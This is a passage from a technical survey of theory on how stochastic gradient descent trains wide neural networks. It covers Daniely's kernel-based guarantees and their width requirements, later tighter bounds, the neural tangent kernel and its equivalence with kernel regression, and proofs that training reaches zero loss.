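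The proof bounds the average loss over all steps, so some step must be good, but not necessarily the last one. A step picked at random meets the same bound on average, and in practice one can compare the networks from several steps on held-out examples.

The norm bound $M$ appears in the conditions on $T$ and $r$ but not in the learning rate, so nobody has to know it in advance. If the network is wide enough, the guarantee compares a run of $T$ steps with every function of norm up to about $\sqrt{T\eta'\varepsilon}$, so longer training extends the comparison to more functions. The required width grows with the square of $T\eta'$, so the guarantee no longer holds for a network of fixed width if training goes on long enough.

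### Why the theorem holds

The proof begins with the untrained network and shows that a good last layer exists for it. To avoid the 2016 theorem's dependence on the number of distinct inputs, Daniely uses the classical kernel algorithm as a device inside the proof. Imagine running SGD directly in the kernel space. After about $(M/\varepsilon)^2$ steps it reaches a function whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and this function has the form

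$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, \kappa(x_i, x),$$

with at most $(M/\varepsilon)^2$ terms and every $|a_i| \le \varepsilon$. Now replace $\kappa(x_i,x)$ by the inner product of the network's own last hidden layers, divided by $r$. The result is linear in the hidden layer at $x$, so it corresponds to a choice of last layer, $W^*$. If the two kernels agree to within $(\varepsilon/M)^2$, the sum changes by at most $(M/\varepsilon)^2 \cdot \varepsilon \cdot (\varepsilon/M)^2 = \varepsilon$. Agreement that close takes a width proportional to $(M/\varepsilon)^4$, which explains the fourth powers in the 2016 theorem. The kernels need to agree only for most inputs $x$. On the rest the prediction cannot exceed a fixed size, and inputs that are rare enough add little to the average loss.

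If the lower layers stayed frozen, SGD would find a last layer as good as $W^*$. The argument is the classical one for kernels, with a bound on the average excess loss of

$$\frac{M^2}{2\eta' T} + O(\eta' A),$$

and the conditions on $\eta'$ and $T$ make both terms at most of order $\varepsilon$. Daniely uses a version of this bound from online learning, where the convex function may be a different one at every step. That freedom is necessary because the lower layers do move, so the last layer has a slightly different problem to solve each time.

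It remains to show that $W^*$ stays good while the features shift under it. As long as the weight matrices have not grown much, the gradient with respect to the lower layers has length at most about $\sqrt{Ar}$. With a learning rate of $\eta'/r$, the weights move by at most $\eta'\sqrt{A/r}$ per step and $T\eta'\sqrt{A/r}$ in total. A change in the weights can change the last hidden layer by at most $\sqrt{Ar}$ times as much. For every input, that layer therefore moves by at most about $T\eta' A$, whereas its typical length is $\sqrt r$. The matrix $W^*$ has norm of about $M/\sqrt r$, so the prediction it gives changes by at most

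$$\frac{M\, T\eta' A}{\sqrt r}.$$

Requiring this to be at most $\varepsilon$ and squaring gives the theorem's width condition, apart from the logarithm. Under that condition, the hidden layer of any input moves by at most a fraction $\varepsilon/M$ of its typical length, which is one percent for $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

This proof accounts only for learning in the last layer. SGD also updates the lower layers, but the proof treats their movement as an error to keep small. If the last layer starts at zero, the first step does not change the lower layers, because their gradients are multiplied by the last layer's weights. Freezing the lower layers would give the same guarantee at a width of order $(M/\varepsilon)^4$, and training them raises the required width by a factor of $M^2$ without improving the bound. Training them may still help in practice, because the theorem only bounds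 the loss from above, and SGD may do far better. At ordinary widths, the proof does not rule out the lower layers moving much more than one percent.

### The width in numbers

The shortest run the theorem allows has $T\eta' = M^2/\varepsilon$. Inserting this into the conditions gives

$$T \gtrsim \frac{M^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,A, \qquad r \gtrsim \frac{M^6}{\varepsilon^4}\,A^2 \log\frac{|\mathcal S|}{\varepsilon\delta} + d .$$

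Without the factors of $A$ and the logarithm, the requirements are:

| $M$ | $\varepsilon$ | Steps, $M^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Neurons per node, $M^6/\varepsilon^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | $10^4$ |
| 10 | 0.1 | $10^4$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 10 | 0.01 | $10^6$ | $10^{14}$ |
| 100 | 0.1 | $10^6$ | $10^{16}$ |

The architecture factor $A$ makes the bounds worse. A network with a single hidden layer has $A = 64$ if the whole input is one unit vector, but $A = 32 \cdot 101 = 3{,}232$ if the input consists of 100 separate coordinates equal to $\pm1$. In the second case, with $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires about 30 million steps and $10^{17}$ neurons. Each step uses a fresh batch, so even with one example per batch the theorem requires $A$ times as many examples as the classical bound for the kernel.

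Each additional fully connected layer multiplies $A$ by 64, and so multiplies the required width by 4,096, which is why the guarantee stops at logarithmic depth. With $n$ sign inputs and $\log_2 n$ hidden layers, $A$ is about $n^7/2$ and the required width includes a factor of about $n^{14}/4$, which is still polynomial. If depth grows faster than $\log n$, the required width grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

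A simple target shows how far these numbers are from what a network needs in order to represent a function. Take the product $x_1x_2$ of two out of 100 sign inputs. Two ReLU neurons and a constant compute it exactly:

$$x_1x_2 = \max(x_1+x_2, 0) + \max(-x_1-x_2, 0) - 1 .$$

The function has norm at least $\sqrt{4950} \approx 70$ under the kernel of one fully connected layer, by the counting argument for fully connected skeletons. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem then requires more than $10^{15}$ neurons, not counting the architecture factor.

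Daniely measures the same gap by the capacity of a class of learning problems, which is the smallest number of examples from which some algorithm can reach an error rate of at most 10% on every problem in the class, with probability at least 0.9. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, the problems that the theorem guarantees SGD will learn have capacity of order $n^{1/3}$, while the class of all functions the network can express has capacity of order $n^2$. With a thousand neurons, these capacities are on the order of ten and a million. The exponent $1/3$ follows from the width condition $M^6 \lesssim n$, which gives $M^2 \lesssim n^{1/3}$, where $M^2$ is the number of examples that norm $M$ requires when the error is fixed. Daniely challenged readers to prove that SGD on this architecture learns some class whose capacity grows faster than $n$.

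### Which functions the guarantee reaches

Daniely's main corollary shows that SGD learns polynomials of any constant degree in polynomial time, as long as their coefficients are at most polynomially large. It covers fully connected networks with random biases and any depth between 2 and $\log n$, whose inputs are either $n$ signs or unit vectors in $n$ dimensions. The result follows from the kernel's power series, in which $b_k$ is the coefficient of $\rho^k$. On unit vectors, a polynomial whose terms all have degree $k$ has kernel norm at most the length of its coefficient vector divided by $\sqrt{b_k}$, and biases make every $b_k$ positive. On sign inputs, the kernel depends on $\langle x,z\rangle/n$, which multiplies the bound by $n^{k/2}$. For constant $k$ this factor is polynomial in $n$, though not small.

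The guarantee for polynomials also covers some logical formulas. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs, such as "$x_1$ and not $x_3$, or $x_2$ and $x_5$", and one in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of ORs. If either the number of terms or the number of variables in each term is constant, then the sign of a suitable constant-degree polynomial computes the formula, and SGD with the logistic or hinge loss learns it. Daniely notes that these classes are a considerable part of what any known method can learn in polynomial time. The classes that known methods can learn but this result doesn't cover include parities, decision lists (chains of if-then rules) and thresholds of polynomials whose coefficients may be arbitrarily large. Similar results hold for convolutional networks with a constant number of convolutional layers.

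The other corollary puts no limit on training time. If the labels come from a continuous function on the unit sphere, then SGD brings the expected loss below any $\varepsilon > 0$, given a small enough learning rate, enough steps and enough width. This strengthens the universal approximation theorem but gives no rate. The missing rate matters because a universal kernel space contains approximations to every continuous function, so only the norm limit $M$ separates targets that are easy to learn from those that are infeasible.

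*Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (Daniely, 2019) considers $m$ random unit vectors with random labels. Under a closely related kernel, some function of norm about $\sqrt m$ fits all of them. With $M = \sqrt m$, the theorem requires at least $m/\varepsilon^2$ fresh examples, more than the $m$ available. It therefore gives no guarantee on new inputs, whose random labels can't be predicted. For photographs, the 2017 paper cites CIFAR-10 experiments in which functions from the kernel space performed nearly as well as the trained network.

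### Starting the last layer at random

Practitioners usually give the last layer random weights like all the others, and the proof above breaks down in that case. A random last layer with $k$ outputs has norm about $\sqrt k$, while the target $W^*$ has norm about $M/\sqrt r$. The classical bound depends on the squared distance between the initial last layer and $W^*$, which is now larger by a factor of about $kr/M^2$. The number of steps would have to grow in proportion to $r$, but the width condition requires $r$ to grow with the square of the number of steps, so no width satisfies both.

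Daniely's theorem for this case is weaker and has a different proof. It covers $k$-class classification with the logistic loss, and only for activations that are bounded and have bounded first and second derivatives, which rules out the ReLU. The data must be separable, meaning that some function of norm at most $M$ scores the correct class at least one higher than every other class. While the network misclassifies more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the gradient of the loss has length at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt r/M$, so each step lowers the expected loss by some minimum amount. The loss starts at about $\log k$ and cannot fall below zero, so the error must drop to about $\varepsilon$ at some step.

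The theorem guarantees this only with probability at least $1/4$ over the joint draw of the initial weights and the examples. The width is again of order $M^6/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the architecture. The number of steps rises to order $M^4/\varepsilon^4$, which is $10^8$ for $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, compared with $10^4$ when the last layer is initialized to zero.

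### Later theorems with smaller networks

In 2019, Daniely brought the width for networks with one hidden layer almost down to the minimum by learning through the hidden weights. The hidden neurons come in pairs with the same incoming weights but opposite outgoing weights, $B$ and $-B$, so the untrained network outputs zero. Because $B$ is very large, the learning rate is divided by $B^2$. A small change in the hidden weights then changes the output a lot, so SGD can fit the data before the neurons' behaviour changes noticeably. Training amounts to SGD on a linear function of fixed features, the gradients of the output with respect to the hidden weights. For the normalized ReLU, the kernel of these features on unit vectors with inner product $\rho$ is $\rho\,(1 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi)$, one part of the neural tangent kernel.

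After about $(M/\varepsilon)^2$ steps, the same order as the classical bound, SGD does at least as well, up to $\varepsilon$, as every function of norm $M$ in this kernel's space. The network has about $(MR/\varepsilon)^2$ weights, up to logarithmic factors. Here $R$ measures how unevenly the inputs are spread, and the average of $\langle u, x\rangle^2$ must be at most $R^2/d$ for every direction $u$. Inputs spread evenly over the sphere have $R = 1$, and inputs all at one point have $R = \sqrt d$. The network can be this small because each hidden neuron supplies $d$ numbers instead of one, and these count as $d$ separate features if the inputs are spread about equally over all directions.

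For $M = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and evenly spread inputs, that is about $10^4$ weights, compared with $10^{10}$ neurons in the earlier theorem, though the comparison is only rough because the norms belong to different kernels. With $n$ inputs and about $n$ hidden neurons, the guaranteed capacity is close to $n^2$, which meets the challenge Daniely had set. The same paper also shows that SGD can memorize any constant fraction of $m$ random points with about $m$ weights, where the best earlier results needed $m^2$. These results all depend on a nonstandard initialization, and Daniely left standard random weights and deeper networks as open questions.

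Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, kept ordinary random hidden weights and almost removed $\varepsilon$ from the width. They also train only the hidden layer of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using the logistic loss. They assume that a function of norm at most one in the kernel space gets every label right by at least a margin $\gamma$. (They also limit the size of the function's weighting on each neuron.) Dividing such a function by $\gamma$ gives one of norm $1/\gamma$ with a margin of one, so $1/\gamma$ plays the part of $M$. For $n$ examples the sufficient width is

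$$\frac{65{,}536}{\gamma^8}\left(\sqrt{2\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}} + \ln\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 .$$

Ji and Telgarsky list an earlier result for deep networks that requires a width of order $1/\varepsilon^{14}$. The improvement comes from bounding more tightly how far the weights move. Daniely's 2017 proof assumes the largest possible gradient at every step. With the logistic loss, an example's gradient shrinks once the network classifies it correctly, and Ji and Telgarsky show that the sum of the gradients grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the width they require by a factor of about 2.3, while $M^6/\varepsilon^4$ would rise by a factor of $10^8$.

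The width is still enormous, about $5 \cdot 10^{14}$ neurons for a margin of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This kind of analysis can't avoid some dependence on the margin, since Ji and Telgarsky also prove that the width must grow polynomially in $1/\gamma$ for the initial gradients to separate the data.

For deep networks, the main obstacle was that the factor $A$ grows exponentially with depth. This happens because the proofs bound the effect of a small weight change on the output by multiplying one worst-case factor per layer. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that near a random starting point the total effect grows only like $h^2$ for $h$ hidden layers, for all inputs at once. The paper proves this on a fine grid of inputs and extends it to the points in between. The grid has exponentially many points,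 but the required width depends on their number only through its logarithm.

Li and colleagues' theorem covers full gradient descent on a fixed training set of $n$ examples that the tangent kernel's features separate with margin $\gamma$. For a network with $h$ layers, the average loss on new data over the run is of order $h^6/(n\gamma^2)$, up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate apart from the power of $h$. An earlier bound by Taheri and colleagues, for smooth activations, required a width of $1/\gamma^{6h+4}$, which is $10^{64}$ for ten layers and a margin of 0.1. Li and colleagues reduce this dependence on depth and margin to $h^{16}/\gamma^8$, or $10^{24}$ in the same example, but their bound on new data requires the width to grow by a further factor of $n^3d$.

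They also ran a small experiment, with 128 neurons in a single hidden layer and labels that depend on two of $d$ coordinates. The theory gives a margin of order $1/d$ for this task, and therefore an error of order $d^2/n$. The measured error was about $0.15\,d^2/n$, so the kernel rate can evidently hold at widths far below what the theorem requires. The test is weak, however, because with six coordinates the whole distribution has only 64 points.

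Regression with the squared loss falls outside Daniely's 2017 theorem, because the squared loss gets steeper without limit as the error grows. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, treat it for deep ReLU networks, and they drop two of the 2017 premises. Their bound holds at the final step of training, and SGD draws its examples repeatedly from one fixed training set. The excess error is of order

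$$n^{-2b/(2b+s)}$$

up to logarithms. Here $b$ measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, with $b = 1/2$ meaning that it lies in the kernel space, and $s$, between 0 and 1, measures the effective size of that space. The rate is minimax-optimal, meaning that no method can improve on it across all targets of the given smoothness. It also covers some targets outside the kernel space, as long as $2b + s > 1$.

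With $b = 1/2$ and no assumption about the size of the space ($s = 1$), the error falls like $1/\sqrt n$ after about $\sqrt n$ steps of gradient descent. For 10,000 examples, the error is of order 0.01 after 100 steps. The sufficient width is then at least $n^{7.5}h^{14}$, or $10^{30}$ neurons per layer before the depth factor $h^{14}$. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same problem for smooth activations. It attributes the difficulty to the tangent features of a deep network, which depend on one another across layers, whereas in a network with one hidden layer each neuron's set of features is independent of the others.

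These theorems now require as many examples as kernel methods do, but the widths they require are still far larger than those of any network used in practice. The layers that do the learning have also changed since 2017. Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues never update the output weights, so the hidden layers do all the learning. The features are still fixed at initialization, because they are the gradients of the untrained network. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, classes targets learned this way as "linear, or fixed representation models" and considers guarantees for them insufficient to explain the practical success of deep learning.

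## The neural tangent kernel and its equivalence with kernel regression

The guarantees in the last section bound a network's loss by tracking its weights. Jacot and colleagues tracked its outputs instead. Their calculation leads to a second kernel, which accounts for learning in every layer. For a very wide network, it also gives a formula for the trained function.

### How the outputs change during training

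Take a network with output $f(x)$, weights $w$ and $n$ training examples, and train it on the squared loss $\frac12\sum_j (f(x_j) - y_j)^2$ by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights then move in continuous time $t$ according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^n \big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)\,\nabla_w f(x_j).$$

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate $\langle \nabla_w f(x), dw/dt\rangle$, which equals

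$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^n \Theta_t(x, x_j)\,\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big), \qquad \Theta_t(x,z) = \langle \nabla_w f(x), \nabla_w f(z)\rangle .$$

The function $\Theta_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$. Its feature vector for an input is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. An error on the example $x_j$ thus changes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to the similarity of their gradients. If $u$ collects the outputs on the training inputs, $y$ the labels, and $H(t)$ the $n \times n$ matrix of tangent kernel values, the training outputs satisfy

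$$\frac{du}{dt} = -H(t)\,(u - y).$$

This equation is exact at any width. If $H(t)$ were constant, the equation would describe kernel regression by gradient flow. In a real network, $H(t)$ depends on the weights, so it is random at initialization and changes during training. The equation also implies that if the smallest eigenvalue of $H(t)$ stays above some $\lambda > 0$, the squared error $\|u-y\|^2$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, however complicated the loss is as a function of the weights.

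### The kernel of a wide network

In a network with one hidden layer, both parts of the kernel are easy to see. Let the inputs have length one, let $\sigma$ be the normalized ReLU, and write

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\sum_{i=1}^r a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle),$$

where all the weights start as independent standard normal numbers. Jacot and colleagues use this convention, the NTK parametrization, which puts the factor $1/\sqrt r$ in front of the sum instead of in the variance of the weights. It matches ordinary training up to a width-dependent factor in each layer's learning rate, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*.

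The derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)/\sqrt r$, and the gradient with respect to $w_i$ is $a_i\,\sigma'(\langle w_i,x\rangle)\,x/\sqrt r$. For two inputs with correlation $\rho = \langle x,z\rangle$ the tangent kernel is therefore

$$\frac1r\sum_{i}\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w_i,z\rangle) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{r}\sum_{i} a_i^2\,\sigma'(\langle w_i,x\rangle)\,\sigma'(\langle w_i,z\rangle).$$

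Each sum is an average over $r$ independent neurons, so at large width the law of large numbers replaces it by its expected value, a step that Halverson (2026) spells out in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*. The randomness of the initial weights drops out. The first average tends to the dual activation $\hat\sigma(\rho)$ and the second to the dual of $\sigma'$, which is the derivative $\hat\sigma'(\rho)$. The neural tangent kernel of this network is

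$$\Theta(\rho) = \hat\sigma(\rho) + \rho\,\hat\sigma'(\rho).$$

At correlation 0.5, $\hat\sigma$ is 0.609 and $\hat\sigma'$ is $1 - \arccos(0.5)/\pi = 2/3$, so

$$\Theta(0.5) = 0.609 + 0.5\cdot\tfrac23 \approx 0.942 .$$

For identical inputs the kernel is $1 + 1 = 2$. The term $\hat\sigma(\rho)$ is the conjugate kernel, because the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is the last hidden layer's output. The other term comes from the hidden weights, and Daniely's 2019 result on networks with almost no excess weights uses this kernel.

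In a deeper network, the gradient with respect to one weight matrix is the outer product of the signal that enters the matrix and the sensitivity of the output to the signal that leaves it. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore the inner product of the entering signals times the inner product of the sensitivities. At large width, the first converges to the conjugate kernel of the layer below, and the second converges to a product with one factor $\hat\sigma'$ for each activation above. The second limit is harder to prove because the sensitivities depend on the same random weights as the signals. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved for the ReLU that replacing those weights with a fresh random copy makes little difference.

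With $\kappa_\ell$ for the conjugate kernel after $\ell$ hidden layers, and $\Theta_0 = \kappa_0 = \rho$, adding up the weight matrices gives Jacot and colleagues' recursion:

$$\Theta_\ell = \kappa_\ell + \hat\sigma'(\kappa_{\ell-1})\,\Theta_{\ell-1}.$$

For inputs with correlation 0.5, adding a second hidden layer gives an NTK value of $0.684 + 0.708\cdot 0.942 \approx 1.35$. The last layer contributes 0.684 of this, the middle weight matrix 0.431 and the first one 0.236. For identical inputs, each weight matrix contributes 1, so a network with $h$ hidden layers has $\Theta_h(x,x) = h+1$. Biases would add a constant to each layer.

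If only the last layer is trained, the tangent kernel reduces to the term $\kappa_h$. Arora and colleagues call such networks weakly trained and place Daniely's kernels in this category, although Daniely's 2017 theorem concerns SGD on all layers. The theorem's proof uses only the learning in the last layer, so its guarantee is in terms of the conjugate kernel.

For inputs whose correlation is not negative, the two kernels rank similarities in the same order but on a different scale. At negative correlations the order can differ, because the tangent kernel dips slightly below zero (to about −0.06 at a correlation of −0.5) and returns to zero at −1, while the conjugate kernel rises steadily from −1 to 1. For one hidden layer the values are:

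| Correlation of the inputs | Conjugate kernel | Tangent kernel | Tangent kernel divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Relative to its value for identical inputs, the tangent kernel falls off faster than the conjugate kernel as inputs become less alike. In the power series, going from $\hat\sigma$ to $\hat\sigma + \rho\hat\sigma'$ multiplies the coefficient of $\rho^k$ by $k+1$, which reduces the norm more for functions of higher degree. The classical bound on the number of examples is proportional to the squared norm times $\Theta(x,x)$, so for a polynomial of degree $k$ it changes by a factor of $2/(k+1)$. The bound is two thirds as large for a quadratic target and twice as large for a constant. Coefficients that were zero stay zero, so a single ReLU layer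 without biases still can't represent a product of three different coordinates.

### Why the kernel stays constant

The law of large numbers determines the kernel only at the start of training. The kernel stays nearly constant afterwards because each neuron's gradient carries the factor $1/\sqrt r$, so fitting the data moves each $w_i$ by a distance of order $1/\sqrt r$. The kernel is an average over these neurons, so it changes by a similarly small amount. The output can still change by order one because it is a sum of $r$ terms, each of which changes by about $1/r$, and training pushes all of them in a useful direction. Jacot and colleagues describe the same effect in deep networks, where the change in each hidden neuron vanishes with width but the collective change still lets the lower layers learn.

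The ReLU needs one more argument because its derivative jumps at zero, so a neuron's contribution to the hidden-weight term changes abruptly if $\langle w_i, x\rangle$ changes sign. This can only happen to neurons for which $\langle w_i, x\rangle$ started within about $1/\sqrt r$ of zero, and these are about a $1/\sqrt r$ fraction of all neurons.

In Jacot and colleagues' experiment with depth-four networks, 200 training steps visibly enlarged the kernel at width 500 but left it almost unchanged at width 10,000. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the kernel fell roughly like $1/r$ as the width $r$ grew, faster than the $1/\sqrt r$ rate their theory guarantees.

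### Each eigenvector at its own rate

With a constant $H$, the equation for the training outputs has the solution

$$u(t) - y = e^{-Ht}\big(u(0) - y\big).$$

The matrix $H$ is symmetric, so any error vector splits into components along the eigenvectors of $H$. The component with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, independently of the other components.

For two training inputs with correlation 0.5 and a network with one hidden layer, the diagonal entries of $H$ are 2 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.942. The eigenvectors of $H$ are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 2.942, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 1.058. If both inputs have the label 1 and the outputs start at zero, about 5% of the error remains at time 1. If the labels are 1 and −1, 35% remains, because the network has to learn different outputs for inputs that are similar under the kernel.

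On real data the rates differ much more. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues computed leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 (for a loss averaged over the examples). The leading eigenvector is nearly constant across the digits. Training halves the error in that direction in 15 units of time, but takes about 640 to do so along the second eigenvector. They then trained networks of different widths toward a target that differed from the initial function only along the second eigenvector. Wider networks followed the predicted straight line to the target more closely. Narrower networks reached the target sooner, possibly because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as a larger learning rate. Jacot and colleagues see the unequal rates as a reason to stop training early, since the directions with small eigenvalues tend to be the noisy ones and training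 fits them last.

The same equation gives the prediction at a new input. If $k(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $f_0$ is the untrained network, then

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^\top H^{-1}\big(I - e^{-Ht}\big)\big(y - u(0)\big).$$

As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes, leaving the kernel regression formula with $\lambda = 0$ plus a term that depends on the random initial function. This term is zero on the training inputs and averages to zero over initializations. Kernel regression therefore gives the mean prediction of infinitely wide networks over random initializations, and a single network's prediction is normally distributed around that mean.

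Jacot and colleagues checked the scatter in the networks' predictions by training ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 on four points of a circle. At both widths, the mean and spread were close to the theoretical values. Lee and colleagues add that this distribution of predictions is not the Bayesian posterior of any probabilistic model. When only the last layer is trained, however, the distribution is the posterior of the Gaussian process with the conjugate kernel.

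### The equivalence theorems

Jacot and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks with smooth activations, the tangent kernel at initialization converges to the kernel of the recursion. They also proved that it stays at that limit during training, uniformly over any fixed time interval $[0,T]$, provided the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the outputs has a bounded integral over that interval, as it does for the squared loss. The proofs take the layer widths to infinity one after another and give no convergence rate. Smoothness excludes the ReLU, but Jacot and colleagues thought the condition was not strictly needed and ran their experiments with the ReLU.

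Arora and colleagues replaced these limits with statements about finite ReLU networks of equal width in all layers. For $h$ hidden layers, two fixed inputs of length at most one, and a failure probability $\delta$, a width of

$$r \gtrsim \frac{h^6}{\varepsilon^4}\,\log\frac{h}{\delta}$$

brings the initial tangent kernel within $(h+1)\varepsilon$ of its limit. Since the kernel is $h+1$ for identical unit inputs, $\varepsilon$ is in effect a relative error. A 10% error with two hidden layers takes 640,000 neurons per layer, before constants and logarithms, and with ten hidden layers it takes $10^{10}$.

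Their main theorem concerns the end of training. It multiplies the network's output by a small constant $c$, trains all layers by gradient flow on the squared loss for unlimited time, and compares the result with kernel regression at a test input $x$ of length one. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the initial weights,

$$|f_{\text{network}}(x) - f_{\text{kernel}}(x)| \le \varepsilon .$$

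The width must be at least some polynomial in $h$, $n$, $1/\lambda_{\min}$, $1/c$ and $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on the training inputs. Because this width depends on the failure probability $\delta$ only through a logarithm, the result extends to exponentially many test inputs at once, so the network's accuracy on a test set matches the kernel's.

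The multiplier $c$ shrinks the random initial function, which would otherwise add a term of order one to every prediction. It also scales the kernel by $c^2$, but this factor cancels in $k(x)^\top H^{-1}y$. The weights then have to move about $1/c$ times as far to produce the same labels, so the network must be wider to keep its kernel constant. One can also make the initial output exactly zero by pairing neurons with opposite outgoing weights, as Daniely did in 2019.

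The eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ matters for two reasons. The slowest component of the error takes time of order $1/\lambda_{\min}$ to decay, and the weights keep moving until then. Inverting $H$ also magnifies errors in its entries, most of all along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Distinct unit inputs always give $\lambda_{\min} > 0$ for a non-polynomial activation in a deep enough network, but the value can be tiny. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, two unit inputs with correlation 0.999 give a value of about 0.016, and adding examples cannot raise it.

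*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* avoids this dependence. It compares the network after $T$ steps with kernel gradient descent after the same $T$ steps, instead of with the final interpolating function. For smooth activations, an initial output of zero and a learning rate $\eta$, the average squared difference between the two functions on new inputs is at most of order

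$$\frac{C^h\, d\,(\eta T)^4}{r},$$

where $d$ is the input dimension and $C$ depends on the activation. Optimal rates for kernel methods then carry over to the network if $r$ is large enough. For a target in the kernel space, with no assumption on the size of that space, the width has to be of order $C^h d\,n^{2.5}$. With 10,000 examples that is $10^{10}$ times the input dimension, even before the factor $C^h$, which grows exponentially with depth.

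### Proofs that training reaches zero loss

In late 2018, before the finite-width equivalence theorem, several groups used the stability of the same matrix to explain why gradient descent fits training data perfectly. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, treat a ReLU network with one hidden layer and fixed random output weights of $\pm1$. They assume bounded labels and unit inputs, no two of them parallel. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the training error then satisfies

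$$\|u(t) - y\|^2 \le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\|u(0) - y\|^2 \qquad\text{if}\qquad r \gtrsim \frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the hidden-weight part of the limiting kernel matrix.

These powers come from a bound on how far the weights move. If every weight vector stays within a distance of order $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$ of its start, few neurons switch on or off, and the smallest eigenvalue of $H(t)$ stays above $\lambda_0/2$. While it does, the error decays exponentially, so each weight vector moves a total distance of order at most $n/(\lambda_0\sqrt r)$. Requiring this to be smaller than $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$ and solving for $r$ gives $n^6/\lambda_0^4$, up to powers of $\delta$. Each step assumes the other, but the weights move continuously, so they would have to reach the distance limit before exceeding it, and the bound on their movement rules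 that out. With 1,000 examples and $\lambda_0 = \delta = 0.1$, the sufficient width is $10^{25}$.

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018), by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, extended such results to SGD on deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones, at widths polynomial in the number of examples and the depth. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2018), by Zou and colleagues, also covers deep networks and shows that the loss has favourable curvature in a region around the random starting point. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021), by Noy, Xu and colleagues, reduced the required width to the depth times the square of the number of examples. It uses a surrogate network whose neurons never switch between on and off, and which can be converted into an ordinary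 ReLU network at any time. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ten layers, the required width is still about $2.5\cdot10^{10}$ neurons.

Zero training loss alone implies little about performance on new data. The theorem of Du and colleagues also holds for random labels, which the network then memorizes.

### Competing with a function or coinciding with one

Du and colleagues remark that Daniely's 2017 theorem does not explain how training reaches zero loss. A competitive guarantee like Daniely's only bounds the loss from above, so it doesn't determine which function the network learns. An equivalence theorem determines that function to within $\varepsilon$ at a typical input, so the network can't do noticeably better or worse than kernel regression.

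The difference between equivalence and a competitive guarantee matters most for targets that are hard to learn with the kernel. Suppose kernel regression with the tangent kernel needs $n^3$ examples to learn some function of $n$ inputs. If the equivalence theorem applies, the network needs about as many. A competitive guarantee would give no useful bound for this target because its norm is large, but SGD might still learn it quickly. Equivalence therefore means that networks wide enough for the theorem share every limitation of the kernel.

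Daniely's competitive guarantee requires less of the data than the equivalence theorem of Arora and colleagues. If the same input occurs twice with different labels, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero and the equivalence theorem does not apply, while Daniely's bound still holds because it covers any distribution. When the equivalence theorem does apply, the function it identifies fits every training label, including the wrong ones. The theorem does not establish how well that function predicts, which has to be worked out from the theory of kernel regression.

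### Finite steps, mini-batches and cross-entropy

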